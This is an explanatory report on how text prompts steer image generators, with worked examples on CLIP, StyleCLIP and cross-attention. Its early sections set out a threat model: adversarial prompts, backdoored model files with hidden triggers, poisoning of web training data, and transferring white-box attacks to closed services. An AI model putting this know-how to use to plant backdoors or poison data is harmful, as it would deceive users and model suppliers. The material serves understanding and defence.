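# How text prompts steer image generators, and where that steering can be attacked

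## What stands between a prompt and a picture, and who could tamper with it?

A text-to-image system produces or alters a picture according to a written description, called the prompt. Two families matter here. Editors built on generative adversarial networks (GANs) alter a picture by changing the short list of numbers from which the GAN produces it. Latent diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Both first convert the prompt into numbers, which then steer the image.

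Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly published latent diffusion model from 2022, serves as the example. It is several generations old. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report that most published attacks and defences use Stable Diffusion, and one of its parts is still in service: according to *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), its text encoder is also one of the two or three text encoders in the later generators SDXL, SD3.5 and FLUX. The parts, in the order in which a prompt passes through them, are these:

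| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The prompt | 77 token numbers |
| Text encoder | 77 token numbers | 77 vectors of 768 numbers each |
| Denoising network | A noisy 64 × 64 × 4 array and the 77 vectors | An estimate of the noise in the array |
| Image decoder | The cleaned 64 × 64 × 4 array | A 512 × 512 colour picture |

### From words to vectors

The tokenizer puts the prompt "a dog on a beach" into lower case and cuts it into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary has 49,152 entries, according to Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Common words are one token each, while an invented word such as "dreambeach" breaks into "dream" and "beach". The tokenizer then adds a start marker before the tokens and an end marker after them, and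 fills the row up to 77 places. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, the filler is more copies of the end marker, 70 in this example, as Kim and No (2026) describe in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*. A prompt can use at most 75 tokens, and the system discards the rest, according to León and Carrasco (2025), in *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image*.

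The text encoder replaces each of the 77 tokens with a vector of 768 numbers. The resulting table of 59,136 numbers, called the prompt's embedding, is all the image generator receives of the text. The encoder is a transformer, a type of network in which the vector at one position depends on the tokens at other positions. In this encoder, each vector depends only on the token at its own position and the tokens before it, as *STEDiff* (2026) explains. The vector at the end marker can therefore contain information from the whole sentence, but the vector for "dog" contains nothing about the beach, which comes later in the prompt.

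### CLIP and the shared space

Stable Diffusion's developers did not train this encoder themselves. They took it, finished, from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021, one for text and one for images. Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet and set the two networks a matching task. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. Combining every text in the batch with every image gives about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are correct. Training adjusts both networks so that the correct combinations get a high similarity and the others a low one. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the text vector *t* and the image vector *v*:

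cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, texts and images share a space in which a photograph of a dog on a beach is closer to "a dog on a beach" than to "a cat on a sofa".

CLIP compares a text with an image using a single text vector, the one at the end marker, after multiplying it by another learned matrix. Stable Diffusion skips this multiplication and takes the whole sequence of vectors, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains. The generator therefore depends on 77 vectors, although CLIP's training target applied directly to only one of them.

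Kim and No tested which of the vectors matter. They collected 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training image almost exactly, and set parts of the embedding to zero. When they kept only the start marker and the words' own vectors, the pictures lost almost all resemblance to the original output, scoring 0.04 on a copy-detection measure where Kim and No count anything above 0.5 as a match. When they removed the words' vectors and kept the end marker and filler, the score was 0.42 and the picture kept its general structure. Memorised prompts are unusual, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones, though *STEDiff* also reports similar pictures from a single end-marker vector. If it does hold, a changed word affects the picture largely through the end marker, where its effect mixes with that of every other word. That would make it hard to predict from the wording alone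 how much a small edit will change the picture.

CLIP also supplies the usual yardstick. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed rating the fit between a caption and an image as

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(t, v), 0)

Observed cosines range from roughly 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1. Papers on image generation also use "CLIP score" for the plain cosine, as this report does below, so a score of 0.3 is a fairly good match.

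This measure is imperfect. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions, one correct and one with a single wrong noun phrase (such as a bicycle for a motorcycle), and the correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of cases. CLIP also often appears at several points in the same experiment. It encodes the prompt and scores the output, and it helped to select the training pictures too. As *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out, the compilers of LAION-2B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, used CLIP to filter it. An error that CLIP makes consistently could go unnoticed at all three points, which is a reason to use human judges as well.

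### Producing a picture without any text

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a latent code, a vector of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator receives real photographs and the generator's images and learns to tell them apart. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to improve too. After training, developers keep only the generator, which produces a picture in one pass. Small changes to the latent code usually produce gradual changes in the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, credit GANs with fast sampling and good visual quality, but describe them as hard to train and mostly successful on data of limited variety. A typical GAN covers one kind of subject, such as faces. GANs don't require text, but a separate editor such as StyleCLIP can add text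 control by using CLIP to decide how to change the latent code.

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. During training, software takes an image *x₀*, picks a step *t* at random and mixes in Gaussian noise *ε*:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The factor ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise is left. The network estimates the noise *ε* from the noisy image and the step number, and training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the noise actually added. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a portion and repeats. Early models needed as many as 1,000 steps, but *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes later variants that skip steps with some loss of quality. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives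 a different picture each time.

Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and restores it, and ran the diffusion on the compressed version. Stable Diffusion 1.5 shrinks each side of the image eightfold. A 512 × 512 colour picture has 786,432 numbers, and its compressed form has 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. The denoising network works only on the smaller array, and the decoder turns the final result into pixels. The denoising network also takes in the text, through cross-attention layers, and a technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens the text's influence on the image.

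### Who can reach which part

The person who types the prompt can influence every stage after the tokenizer. So can any software that rewrites the prompt first, such as an interface that expands short requests or a filter of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe, which corrects suspicious prompts. An honest user may therefore end up with wording that someone else chose. An *adversarial prompt* is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that the image does not match the wording. The alteration can be a single character, a word or a rewritten sentence.

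Whoever supplies the model file controls the numbers inside the networks. Truong and colleagues name the wide circulation of finished models on public sites as one of two main reasons why diffusion models are exposed to attack. On one such site, Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page kept the tokenizer, the text encoder, the denoising network and the autoencoder in separate folders, so a supplier could swap just one of them. RunwayML later took its page down, and a third party put up an archival copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Nothing suggests that the copy is unfaithful, but a downloader can check it only against a trusted fingerprint of the original files. File names don't identify a model, because many unrelated models ship under the same default name, as *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* notes. The danger is that a supplied model may contain a *backdoor*, which is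 hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word or a symbol. Without the trigger the model can work normally, so an ordinary trial run may not reveal the backdoor.

*Data poisoning* means adding chosen examples to the training data to change what the model learns, and it requires no access to the model file. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' description of the first version, lists subsets of LAION-2B as the training data. That collection holds two billion image–text pairs from the web, so anyone who publishes captioned pictures is a potential contributor. CompVis did not remove duplicates, and the card reports some memorisation of images that occur more than once, which suggests that repetition gives an example extra weight. Poisoned data can plant a backdoor, but it can also shift the meaning of an ordinary word without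 a trigger.

The last point of attack is an input image. Stable Diffusion can start from a compressed input image instead of pure noise, and add-ons such as IP-Adapter turn a reference image into a second kind of prompt. The sender of such an image can tamper with it to mislead the person who uses it. The owner of a photograph can use a similar technique defensively by adding a *protective perturbation*, a faint change meant to make automated editing fail.

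How much an attacker can do on any of these routes depends on their access to the model. With *white-box access*, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input would move the output furthest. With *black-box access*, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Everyone has white-box access to an openly published model, while a commercial service normally gives its users only black-box access. But an attacker could prepare a prompt on the public CLIP encoder and then try it on a closed service that contains the same encoder. How well that works will vary, since newer systems rely on CLIP less. In FLUX, for example, CLIP contributes one vector for the whole prompt alongside the output of a second encoder, T5, which was trained on text alone, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025).

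### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the output meets the attacker's stated goal. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing the goal and how successes were counted. Suppose an altered prompt spoils one picture in ten. The success rate is 10% if each picture is counted separately, but 65% if a prompt counts as broken when any of ten independent pictures is wrong. Failures that would have happened without the attack should also be subtracted. CompVis concedes that the model does poorly on a plain request for a red cube on top of a blue sphere, so a wrong picture for that prompt is not evidence of an attack.

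That sort of failure is one of *robustness*, in which an innocent prompt produces a picture that does not match it, whether by accident or because someone interfered. In *misuse*, the user asks for disallowed content, such as sexual images of a real person, and tries to get past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues call these two problems robustness and safety, and *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) likewise separates the appearance of objects the prompt never mentioned from harmful requests. The sections that follow are mainly about robustness. Some cases involve both problems, such as a backdoor that makes an innocent prompt produce a violent picture. These belong with robustness because the user did not ask for the harmful content.

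## How does text steer a GAN-based image editor?

The first GANs that drew from captions had to learn from captioned pictures. In *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016), Reed, Akata and colleagues gave their GAN an encoded caption as an extra input during training, and it learned to produce plausible birds and flowers. AttnGAN (2018) added an attention mechanism so that different words of the caption guide different regions of the picture, as *Deep Image Synthesis from Intuitive User Input* (2021) explains. But captioned collections were small. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the bird collection many of these models used has about 12,000 training pairs, and the more varied MS COCO has 82,000.

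StyleGAN, a family of GANs from Nvidia, learns from pictures alone. The face version trained on 70,000 portraits and produces very realistic faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. But to get a control for beards, users had to search the generator's internal numbers by hand or collect labelled pictures of people with and without beards. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) avoids both by adding CLIP, which can rate how well a picture fits a phrase. It leaves both trained models unchanged and looks for changes to the latent code that bring the picture closer to the phrase. The text never enters the generator, and it affects the edit only through the single vector that CLIP uses for the comparison.

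### The numbers an editor can change

StyleGAN2, the GAN used in most of these editors, generates a face in two stages. First, a small eight-layer network converts 512 random numbers into another 512 numbers, the vector *w*. The main network then starts from a fixed 4 × 4 grid and enlarges it over 18 layers into the finished picture, with *w* adjusting what each layer does.

Normally all 18 layers receive the same *w*. An editor can instead give each layer its own vector, which makes 18 × 512 = 9,216 adjustable numbers. Researchers call the space of these longer codes W+. It is useful because the early layers control global features such as position, the middle ones control structure and the last ones control colour, as *CoralStyleCLIP* (Revanur, Basu and colleagues, 2023) summarises. An editor can therefore change hair colour without changing the early layers' vectors.

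Style space, or S, is one step closer to the image than W+. Each layer converts its W+ vector into style values, and each value adjusts one channel (one of the feature maps the layer computes). *StyleMC* (Kocasarı, Dirik and colleagues, 2021) uses style codes of 9,088 numbers. W+ has about as many, but each of those can affect every channel in its layer. S is therefore more *disentangled*, meaning that it is easier to find a number that changes one visible attribute and little else.

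A face that StyleGAN has generated comes with its code, but a photograph does not. Before editing a photograph, the software has to find a code that reproduces it, a step called GAN inversion. StyleCLIP leaves this to e4e, a separately trained encoder that estimates the W+ code in one pass:

w_s = E(photo), with G(w_s) ≈ photo

Here E is the encoder and G is the generator. The software can then calculate the style code from w_s if it needs one. The match is only approximate, so the user edits a reconstruction, and any detail the code misses is lost before the prompt is applied. A closer match is not always better. Revanur and colleagues mention an inversion method that reproduced photographs more faithfully but produced codes that were harder to edit.

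### Latent optimisation

The most direct of StyleCLIP's three methods searches for a new code each time. Starting from w_s, it looks for the code *w* that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(w) = D_CLIP(G(w), t) + λ_L2 ‖w − w_s‖₂ + λ_ID L_ID(w)

The first term is the distance between the picture and the prompt *t*, measured as one minus the cosine of their CLIP embeddings. It is the only term that asks for a change, since the other two are zero at the starting point. The second term grows as the code moves away from w_s, which discourages large changes of any kind. The third compares the two faces:

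L_ID(w) = 1 − cos(R(G(w_s)), R(G(w)))

R is ArcFace, a face recognition network. This term is small if ArcFace produces similar vectors for the old and new faces. The factors λ_L2 and λ_ID set how much weight the restraints have relative to the prompt.

The software generates a picture, computes the sum and works out how a small change to each of the 9,216 numbers would affect the sum. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the sum, and repeats the process 200 to 300 times. This works with any prompt and needs no training, but one edit takes 98 seconds on a GTX 1080Ti, a consumer graphics card.

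The weights also need adjusting for each edit. The identity term should be strong for "a blonde person" but has to be weaker for a prompt that names a celebrity, because that edit is supposed to change who the person looks like. Patashnik and colleagues found the method so sensitive to these settings that they left it out of their comparison with other editors.

### A mapper for each prompt

The second method moves the work into training. For one prompt, say "surprised", Patashnik and colleagues trained a network called a mapper, which reads the code of any face and outputs the step to add to it. The mapper consists of three small networks of four layers each. They handle the coarse, medium and fine parts of the code:

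M_t(w) = (M_c(w_c), M_m(w_m), M_f(w_f))

Revanur and colleagues, who built a similar mapper, assigned layers 1 to 4 to the coarse group, 5 to 8 to the medium group and 9 to 18 to the fine group. The split lets a developer switch off edits at one level of detail. For haircuts, Patashnik and colleagues trained only the coarse and medium networks, which kept the colours unchanged and gave slightly better pictures. They also tried one large network instead of three, but it failed to make all the changes a celebrity prompt required and sometimes altered the background colour.

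The training loss has the same three parts as before, except that the second now penalises the size of the step. The identity term was essential, because without it the mapper changed the person's identity. Doubling the penalty on large steps did not fully fix this, so even a small step in the latent code can change a face a lot.

Training the mapper takes 10 to 12 hours per prompt, after which each edit takes 75 milliseconds. Optimisation takes 98 seconds per edit, so the mapper saves time overall only after roughly 370 to 440 edits with the same prompt. It could suit an app with a "curly hair" button, but not a user who types a new prompt each time.

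The mapper can give every face a different step. To measure how much the steps differ in direction, Patashnik and colleagues inverted the test portraits of the CelebA-HQ collection and ran the codes through several trained mappers. For a given prompt, the mean cosine similarity between two faces' steps was between 0.73 (purple hair) and 0.84 (afro and curly hair). Two random directions in a space of 9,216 numbers are almost at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.01, so the steps pointed in very similar directions by comparison. A single averaged direction would have a mean cosine of about 0.85 to 0.92 with the individual steps (the square root of the pairwise figure).

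That suggests that one direction per prompt could produce most of the edit for every face. It isn't proof, because the similarity figures only describe what the mappers learned. A mapper that learned to apply nearly the same step to every face would give high similarities even if each face needed its own.

### One direction for every picture

StyleCLIP's third method, global directions, builds on this observation. It works in S, and the direction it finds for a prompt applies to any picture from the same generator.

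The user supplies a short target text, such as "a sports car", and a short neutral description, such as "a car". CLIP's vector for a single phrase depends partly on incidental wording, so the software puts each text into 80 sentence templates ("a bad photo of a …", "a painting of a …") and averages the resulting vectors. It then subtracts the neutral average from the target average and scales the difference to length 1. The result, Δt, is the direction in CLIP's space from "a car" to "a sports car".

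The software must also measure how each style channel changes a picture. For each channel, it takes 100 style codes, raises and lowers the channel by five times its usual spread, and generates both pictures. CLIP encodes each pair, and the average difference, Δi_c, shows how channel *c* changes a picture's CLIP encoding. This is the slowest step, at about four hours, but it runs only once per generator because it doesn't involve a prompt.

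When a prompt arrives, the rest is arithmetic. The relevance of a channel is the dot product of the two directions, and the software ignores channels whose relevance is below a cut-off β:

r_c = Δi_c · Δt

Δs_c = r_c if |r_c| ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

In *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (Baba, Nishida and Nishida, 2023), the software then divides all the values by the largest, so the most relevant channel gets the value 1. The edited picture is G(s + αΔs), where *s* is the style code of the original and α is the strength of the edit. A negative α reverses the edit, so the direction for grey hair makes hair darker.

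Suppose a user wants to add glasses to a portrait. The numbers in this example are made up, and it uses two dimensions in CLIP's space instead of hundreds and four style channels instead of thousands. The averaged vector for "a face" is (0.90, 0.40), and the one for "a face with glasses" is (0.60, 0.80). Dividing their difference, (−0.30, 0.40), by its length, 0.5, gives Δt = (−0.6, 0.8). The user sets β to 0.10 and α to 3.

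| Channel (what it changes) | Δi_c | Relevance r_c | After cut-off and rescaling | Old style value | New style value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frames around the eyes) | (−0.20, 0.25) | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 (dark line across the nose) | (−0.08, 0.14) | 0.16 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 (wrinkles) | (−0.08, 0.04) | 0.08 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.00 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For channel 1, the relevance is (−0.20 × −0.6) + (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.32. The wrinkle channel also has some relevance, as it might if people with glasses in CLIP's training pictures were older than average. Setting β to 0.10 excludes it. If β were 0.05, the wrinkle channel would stay in with a rescaled value of 0.25 and its style value would rise from 1.1 to 1.85, so the person would look older as well as getting glasses.

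Patashnik and colleagues show the same effect with real pictures. At a high cut-off, "grey hair" changed only the hair, but lower cut-offs also added wrinkles and changed the shape of the face. An edit meant to make someone look older needs a lower cut-off, because looking older involves hair, skin and wrinkles together. As a starting point for faces, they chose a cut-off that left only 20 channels active.

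The costs of the three methods on the same graphics card compare as follows:

| StyleCLIP method | Preparation | Time per edit | Space | Does the step depend on the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent optimisation | None | 98 s | W+ | Yes |
| Mapper | 10–12 h for each prompt | 75 ms | W+ | Yes |
| Global direction | 4 h for each generator | 72 ms | S | No |

Global directions are weaker than the mapper on very specific requests, although they look like the best choice in the table. For the prompt "Trump", the global direction produced the blonde hair and the squint but missed his likeness, while the mapper came closer. Both methods produced a mohawk. For "without wrinkles", the global direction removed the wrinkles and changed little else, while the mapper failed. Patashnik and colleagues based these judgements on example pictures, so the examples show typical strengths rather than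 success rates.

### How much the settings matter

Global directions also assume that the direction between two texts in CLIP's space matches the direction between the corresponding pictures. Patashnik and colleagues expected this to hold approximately where CLIP had seen plenty of training data, but Baba and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. They replaced the text difference with a direction calculated from pictures. They retrieved 100 portraits that fitted the instruction well and 100 that fitted it badly, and used the direction that best separated the two groups. Two raters judged 95.7% of the resulting edits natural, compared with 82.0% for StyleCLIP when the neutral text was "face" and 76.9% when it was "male face" or "female face". The raters agreed only moderately on what looked natural, and the experiment changed two things at once, because the new method also needs no neutral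 text. Still, a more precise neutral text made StyleCLIP's pictures less natural, which few users would expect.

The same experiments showed how narrow the usable range of settings can be. Too large an α exaggerated the edits. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 made some edits fail completely, because the rescaling step divides by zero when no channel passes the cut-off. A low β let in irrelevant changes.

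StyleMC, an editor by Kocasarı and colleagues, needs neither the neutral text nor the four hours of preparation. It optimises one shared step in S over 128 random pictures, using a CLIP term and an identity term much like StyleCLIP's. This takes about five seconds per prompt on a faster graphics card, partly because the search uses only the layers up to 256 × 256 pixels. Kocasarı and colleagues also tried changing a single style channel, which was enough for blonde hair, but the attempt at a mohawk caused unrelated changes such as eyeglasses. Even in S, then, many everyday words correspond to a combination of channels, and the editor has to use the right combination.

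None of these methods specifies where in the picture to make the change. Revanur and colleagues addressed this by learning a mask for each layer along with the edit. Each layer uses its edited features inside the mask and the unedited code's features outside it, so adding a mohawk should not change the collar. The more accurate version of their method needs about an hour of training.

### Other ways to get from text to code

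*TediGAN* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which came out shortly before StyleCLIP, uses trained encoders to turn both pictures and descriptions into codes in StyleGAN's latent space. To edit a photograph, the software inverts it and then replaces some layers' vectors with those from the text, a technique called style mixing. A further optimisation for each picture keeps the person recognisable. *Collaborative Diffusion for Multi-Modal Face Generation and Editing* (2023) describes the same style-mixing procedure for masks, which can also supply codes.

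Style mixing requires someone to decide which layers control which attribute. It also swaps in a vector that describes a whole face, whereas StyleCLIP adds a difference to the existing vector. TediGAN failed on all three prompts in Patashnik and colleagues' comparison, but they tested an updated version that already used CLIP, so the result is not a direct test of the original method. *Towards Open-World Text-Guided Face Image Generation and Manipulation* (2021), the TediGAN team's follow-up, added a second strategy for pictures and texts outside the original training data.

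FFCLIP, from *One Model to Edit Them All* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), needs neither a manual choice of layers nor separate training for each prompt. The team trained one network per type of picture, using 44 prompts for faces that covered emotions, hair, age and make-up. The network compares the prompt's CLIP vector with the 18 vectors of the W+ code and computes a weight for each of the 18, so "angry" and "purple hair" can act on different layers without anyone choosing them. It does this in four blocks in a row, which refine the step before the software adds it to the code.

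Each training prompt had a single meaning, but the trained network also accepted combinations, such as a beard with a mohawk. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, the prompt "bald" works with FFCLIP, while StyleCLIP leaves some hair. But because the network was trained on only those 44 prompts, it is less reliable for unusual requests than latent optimisation, which runs a new search for every prompt.

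*CLIP2GAN* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) trains a network without text prompts. The network learns to convert CLIP's vector for a portrait into a W+ code that reproduces the portrait. Since CLIP places matching texts and pictures close together, the same network can also convert the vector of a text. To edit a photograph, the software adds the code for the text, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, to the code for the photograph. The photograph must also pass through CLIP, which reduces it to 512 numbers, and this degraded hair detail, skin texture and background. Wang and colleagues added a discriminator during training to make the results look realistic, though it cannot recover the person's actual skin texture.

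### Putting the text inside the generator

All these editors only work on the kind of subject their StyleGAN can draw. In early 2023, two groups returned to the older idea of training a GAN on captions, this time with CLIP as the text encoder and hundreds of millions of pictures.

Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN-T*, first gave the CLIP vector of the prompt to the small network that produces *w*, together with the random numbers. The random numbers dominated, and the pictures matched the prompts poorly. So they let the text skip that network and attached its vector directly to the result:

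w = [f(z), c_text]

f(z) comes from the random numbers, and c_text comes from the prompt. Each layer derives three vectors from *w*, multiplies the first two element by element, and adds the third. This gives the text a stronger influence on the style values than a plain sum would.

During training, a CLIP loss also rewards pictures that fit their prompts. Too much weight on it produced visible artefacts, so the team kept it low while training the generator. They then froze the generator and trained only the text encoder for two days, with the CLIP loss weighted 250 times as heavily. This improved the match between text and picture without the artefacts.

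To edit an image, the software keeps f(z), the random part, fixed and gradually replaces the old prompt's vector with the new one, so it no longer has to search for a direction. The subject then tends to stay in the same place while its style changes.

The user can also apply truncation, which moves f(z) towards its average. The pictures then fit the prompt better but look more alike. One vector represents the whole sentence, and StyleGAN-T sometimes attaches an attribute to the wrong object. Sauer and colleagues identify CLIP as the likely cause and suggest that a larger language model would help.

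GigaGAN, the model by Kang and colleagues, feeds in the text twice. It takes the 77 vectors from CLIP's text encoder and refines them with a few additional layers. The vector at the end marker joins the random numbers and helps to determine *w*, which adjusts every layer and also selects the blend of filters that each layer applies. The vectors of the other tokens enter through cross-attention, so a region of the picture can draw on "crochet" more than on "tabletop":

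w = M(z, t_global)

x = G(w, t_local)

Cross-attention did less than changes in training to make GigaGAN's pictures match their prompts. In small test versions of the model, adding attention layers raised the CLIP score from 0.228 to 0.235, and training the networks to reject pictures paired with the wrong caption raised it further, to 0.254. Adding a CLIP loss later raised the score from 0.263 to 0.280, though CLIP was then used for both training and scoring. Kang and colleagues concede that the full model still falls short of commercial systems of the time in realism and in following the prompt.

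GigaGAN can use different prompts at different layers. Kang and colleagues generated "a cube on tabletop", then gave the second half of the layers a prompt for a crochet-textured cube. The cube kept its shape and position but took on the new texture, and cross-attention confined the change to the cube without a mask. In both projects, the edited pictures had been generated by the model itself, so a photograph would still need inversion first.

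Most users don't have the hardware to train such a model. StyleGAN-T took four weeks on 64 data-centre GPUs, or about 1,800 GPU-days, and GigaGAN took 4,783 GPU-days. StyleCLIP runs on a single consumer GPU if the StyleGAN has already been trained. Text-conditioned GANs from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *TextPixs* (2025), a paper on a diffusion model, covers text-conditioned GANs in general under the heading of a "GAN era", but that doesn't mean all work on them has stopped.

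## How does text steer a latent diffusion model?

In a latent diffusion model, the denoising network takes the prompt's vectors as an input during training and at every step of generating a picture, so the text influences each picture many times. GAN-based editors, by contrast, usually add text control to a generator that was trained only on pictures.

### Learning from captions

Training has two stages, and text is used only in the second. Rombach and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on pictures alone. Penalising only pixel errors tends to blur the results, so they used a perceptual loss, which compares the features a recognition network extracts from the original and restored pictures, and a discriminator that evaluates small patches, much as in a GAN.

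They also compared compression levels, using the same computing budget to train models that shrank each side of the picture by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. Models with little compression learned slowly. At a factor of 32, quality soon stopped improving, probably because the autoencoder had discarded too much. After two million training steps, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the one with no compression. FID measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

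The decoder can't restore details missing from the compressed array, whatever the prompt asks for. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) therefore raised the array's depth from 4 numbers per position to 16 for Stable Diffusion 3, and the FID of restored pictures fell from 2.41 to 1.06.

In the second stage, the denoising network learns from captioned pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it is a U-Net with 860 million parameters. A U-Net shrinks the array in stages and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. As in training without text, it learns to estimate the added noise, but it now also receives the caption's vectors. Training minimises

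L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise the software added, ε_θ is the U-Net's estimate of that noise, z_t is the noisy array at step *t*, *y* is the caption and τ is the text encoder.

The caption lowers this loss only when it helps the network estimate the noise, and no part of the loss measures whether the picture fits its caption. The caption should help most when there is a lot of noise, because the array could then belong to many different pictures and "a dog on a beach" rules most of them out. With little noise, the dog is already visible, so the text should matter most in the early steps of generation. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that fits this expectation, which found that the output of the text layers settles early, after which the model mostly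 improves fidelity.

Rombach and colleagues' original model trained its text encoder and U-Net together. Stable Diffusion 1.5 keeps CLIP's encoder frozen, so its U-Net has to use CLIP's vectors as they are. If two prompts produce almost the same vectors, the U-Net receives little information that distinguishes them.

### Cross-attention with three tokens

The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by three learned matrices:

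Q = φ(z_t) W_Q

K = τ(y) W_K

V = τ(y) W_V

φ(z_t) is the U-Net's current description of the image, with one vector for each position. The queries Q therefore come from the image, and both the keys K and the values V come from the text. The layer combines them as follows:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of image position and token, and *d* is the length of a key. For each position, the softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The output for that position is the weighted average of the tokens' values.

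In this example with made-up numbers, the prompt has three tokens, "dog", "on" and "beach", and the query comes from a position where the dog might appear. The query is (2, 1, 0, 1), so *d* is 4 and √d is 2. The first number of each value stands for fur and the second for sand.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √d | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.665 | (1.0, 0.0) |
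| on | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| beach | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.245 | (0.0, 1.0) |

The output is 0.665 + 0.009 = 0.674 for fur and 0.009 + 0.245 = 0.254 for sand, so this position moves mainly towards dog.

Suppose that changing the last word raises its scaled score from 2 to 3 without changing its value. The weights become 0.468, 0.063 and 0.468, and the output becomes 0.475 for both fur and sand. The weight on "dog" falls by almost a third, although its key and value stay the same. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77 places share the weight, including the markers and the filler. Changing an early word also alters the vectors of later words, so replacing "dog" would change the key and value of "beach".

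A real layer runs several such calculations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own matrices. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 195 heads across its cross-attention layers. The text vectors stay the same throughout the process, as *Padding Tone* (2025) points out, while the queries change as the picture emerges. For each token, the weights at all positions form a map of where the token acts, and some editing methods alter this map directly.

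### Strengthening the prompt

Cross-attention gives the network access to the prompt but doesn't determine how strongly the finished picture follows it. Classifier guidance, an older way to strengthen this effect, uses a separate image classifier. At each step, the software calculates how to change the noisy image to make the classifier more confident in the desired label. The classifier has to work on noisy images, so an ordinary one usually isn't suitable.

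Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, also noted that classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, as an attacker does to fool a classifier. Guided images might therefore score better on classifier-based measures partly because they fool classifiers. StyleCLIP's latent optimisation raises a similar concern, since it follows CLIP's gradient.

Their alternative needs only the diffusion model. During training, the software sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, so the same network learns to estimate noise with and without text. To make a picture, it runs the network both ways at each step and exaggerates the difference:

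ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(y) − ε(∅))

ε(∅) is the prediction without the prompt, ε(y) is the prediction with it, and *s* is the guidance scale. A scale of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and anything higher goes past it. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) writes the formula this way. Ho and Salimans write it as (1 + w) ε(y) − w ε(∅), where *w* is *s* − 1, so a scale of 7.5 in one paper is 6.5 in another.

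Consider one number in the array at one step. The network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a scale of 7.5, the guided estimate is

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95

Suppose a small edit to the prompt raises the second prediction from 0.3 to 0.32. The estimate is now

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.32 − 0.2) = 1.10

A change of 0.02 in the network's prediction has become a change of 0.15 in the estimate that the software uses. The edit still accounts for a fifth of the prompt's effect (0.02 of 0.1 before scaling, 0.15 of 0.75 after). This 7.5-fold increase doesn't carry over directly to the finished picture, because the software removes only part of the estimated noise at each step, and the network then makes two new predictions from the result, which can shrink or enlarge the difference. But a high scale does give the whole prompt, including any harmful edit, more influence relative to what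 the model would draw without text.

The method works because the two predictions together contain an implicit classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a caption given a noisy image *z* is proportional to

p(z | y) / p(z)

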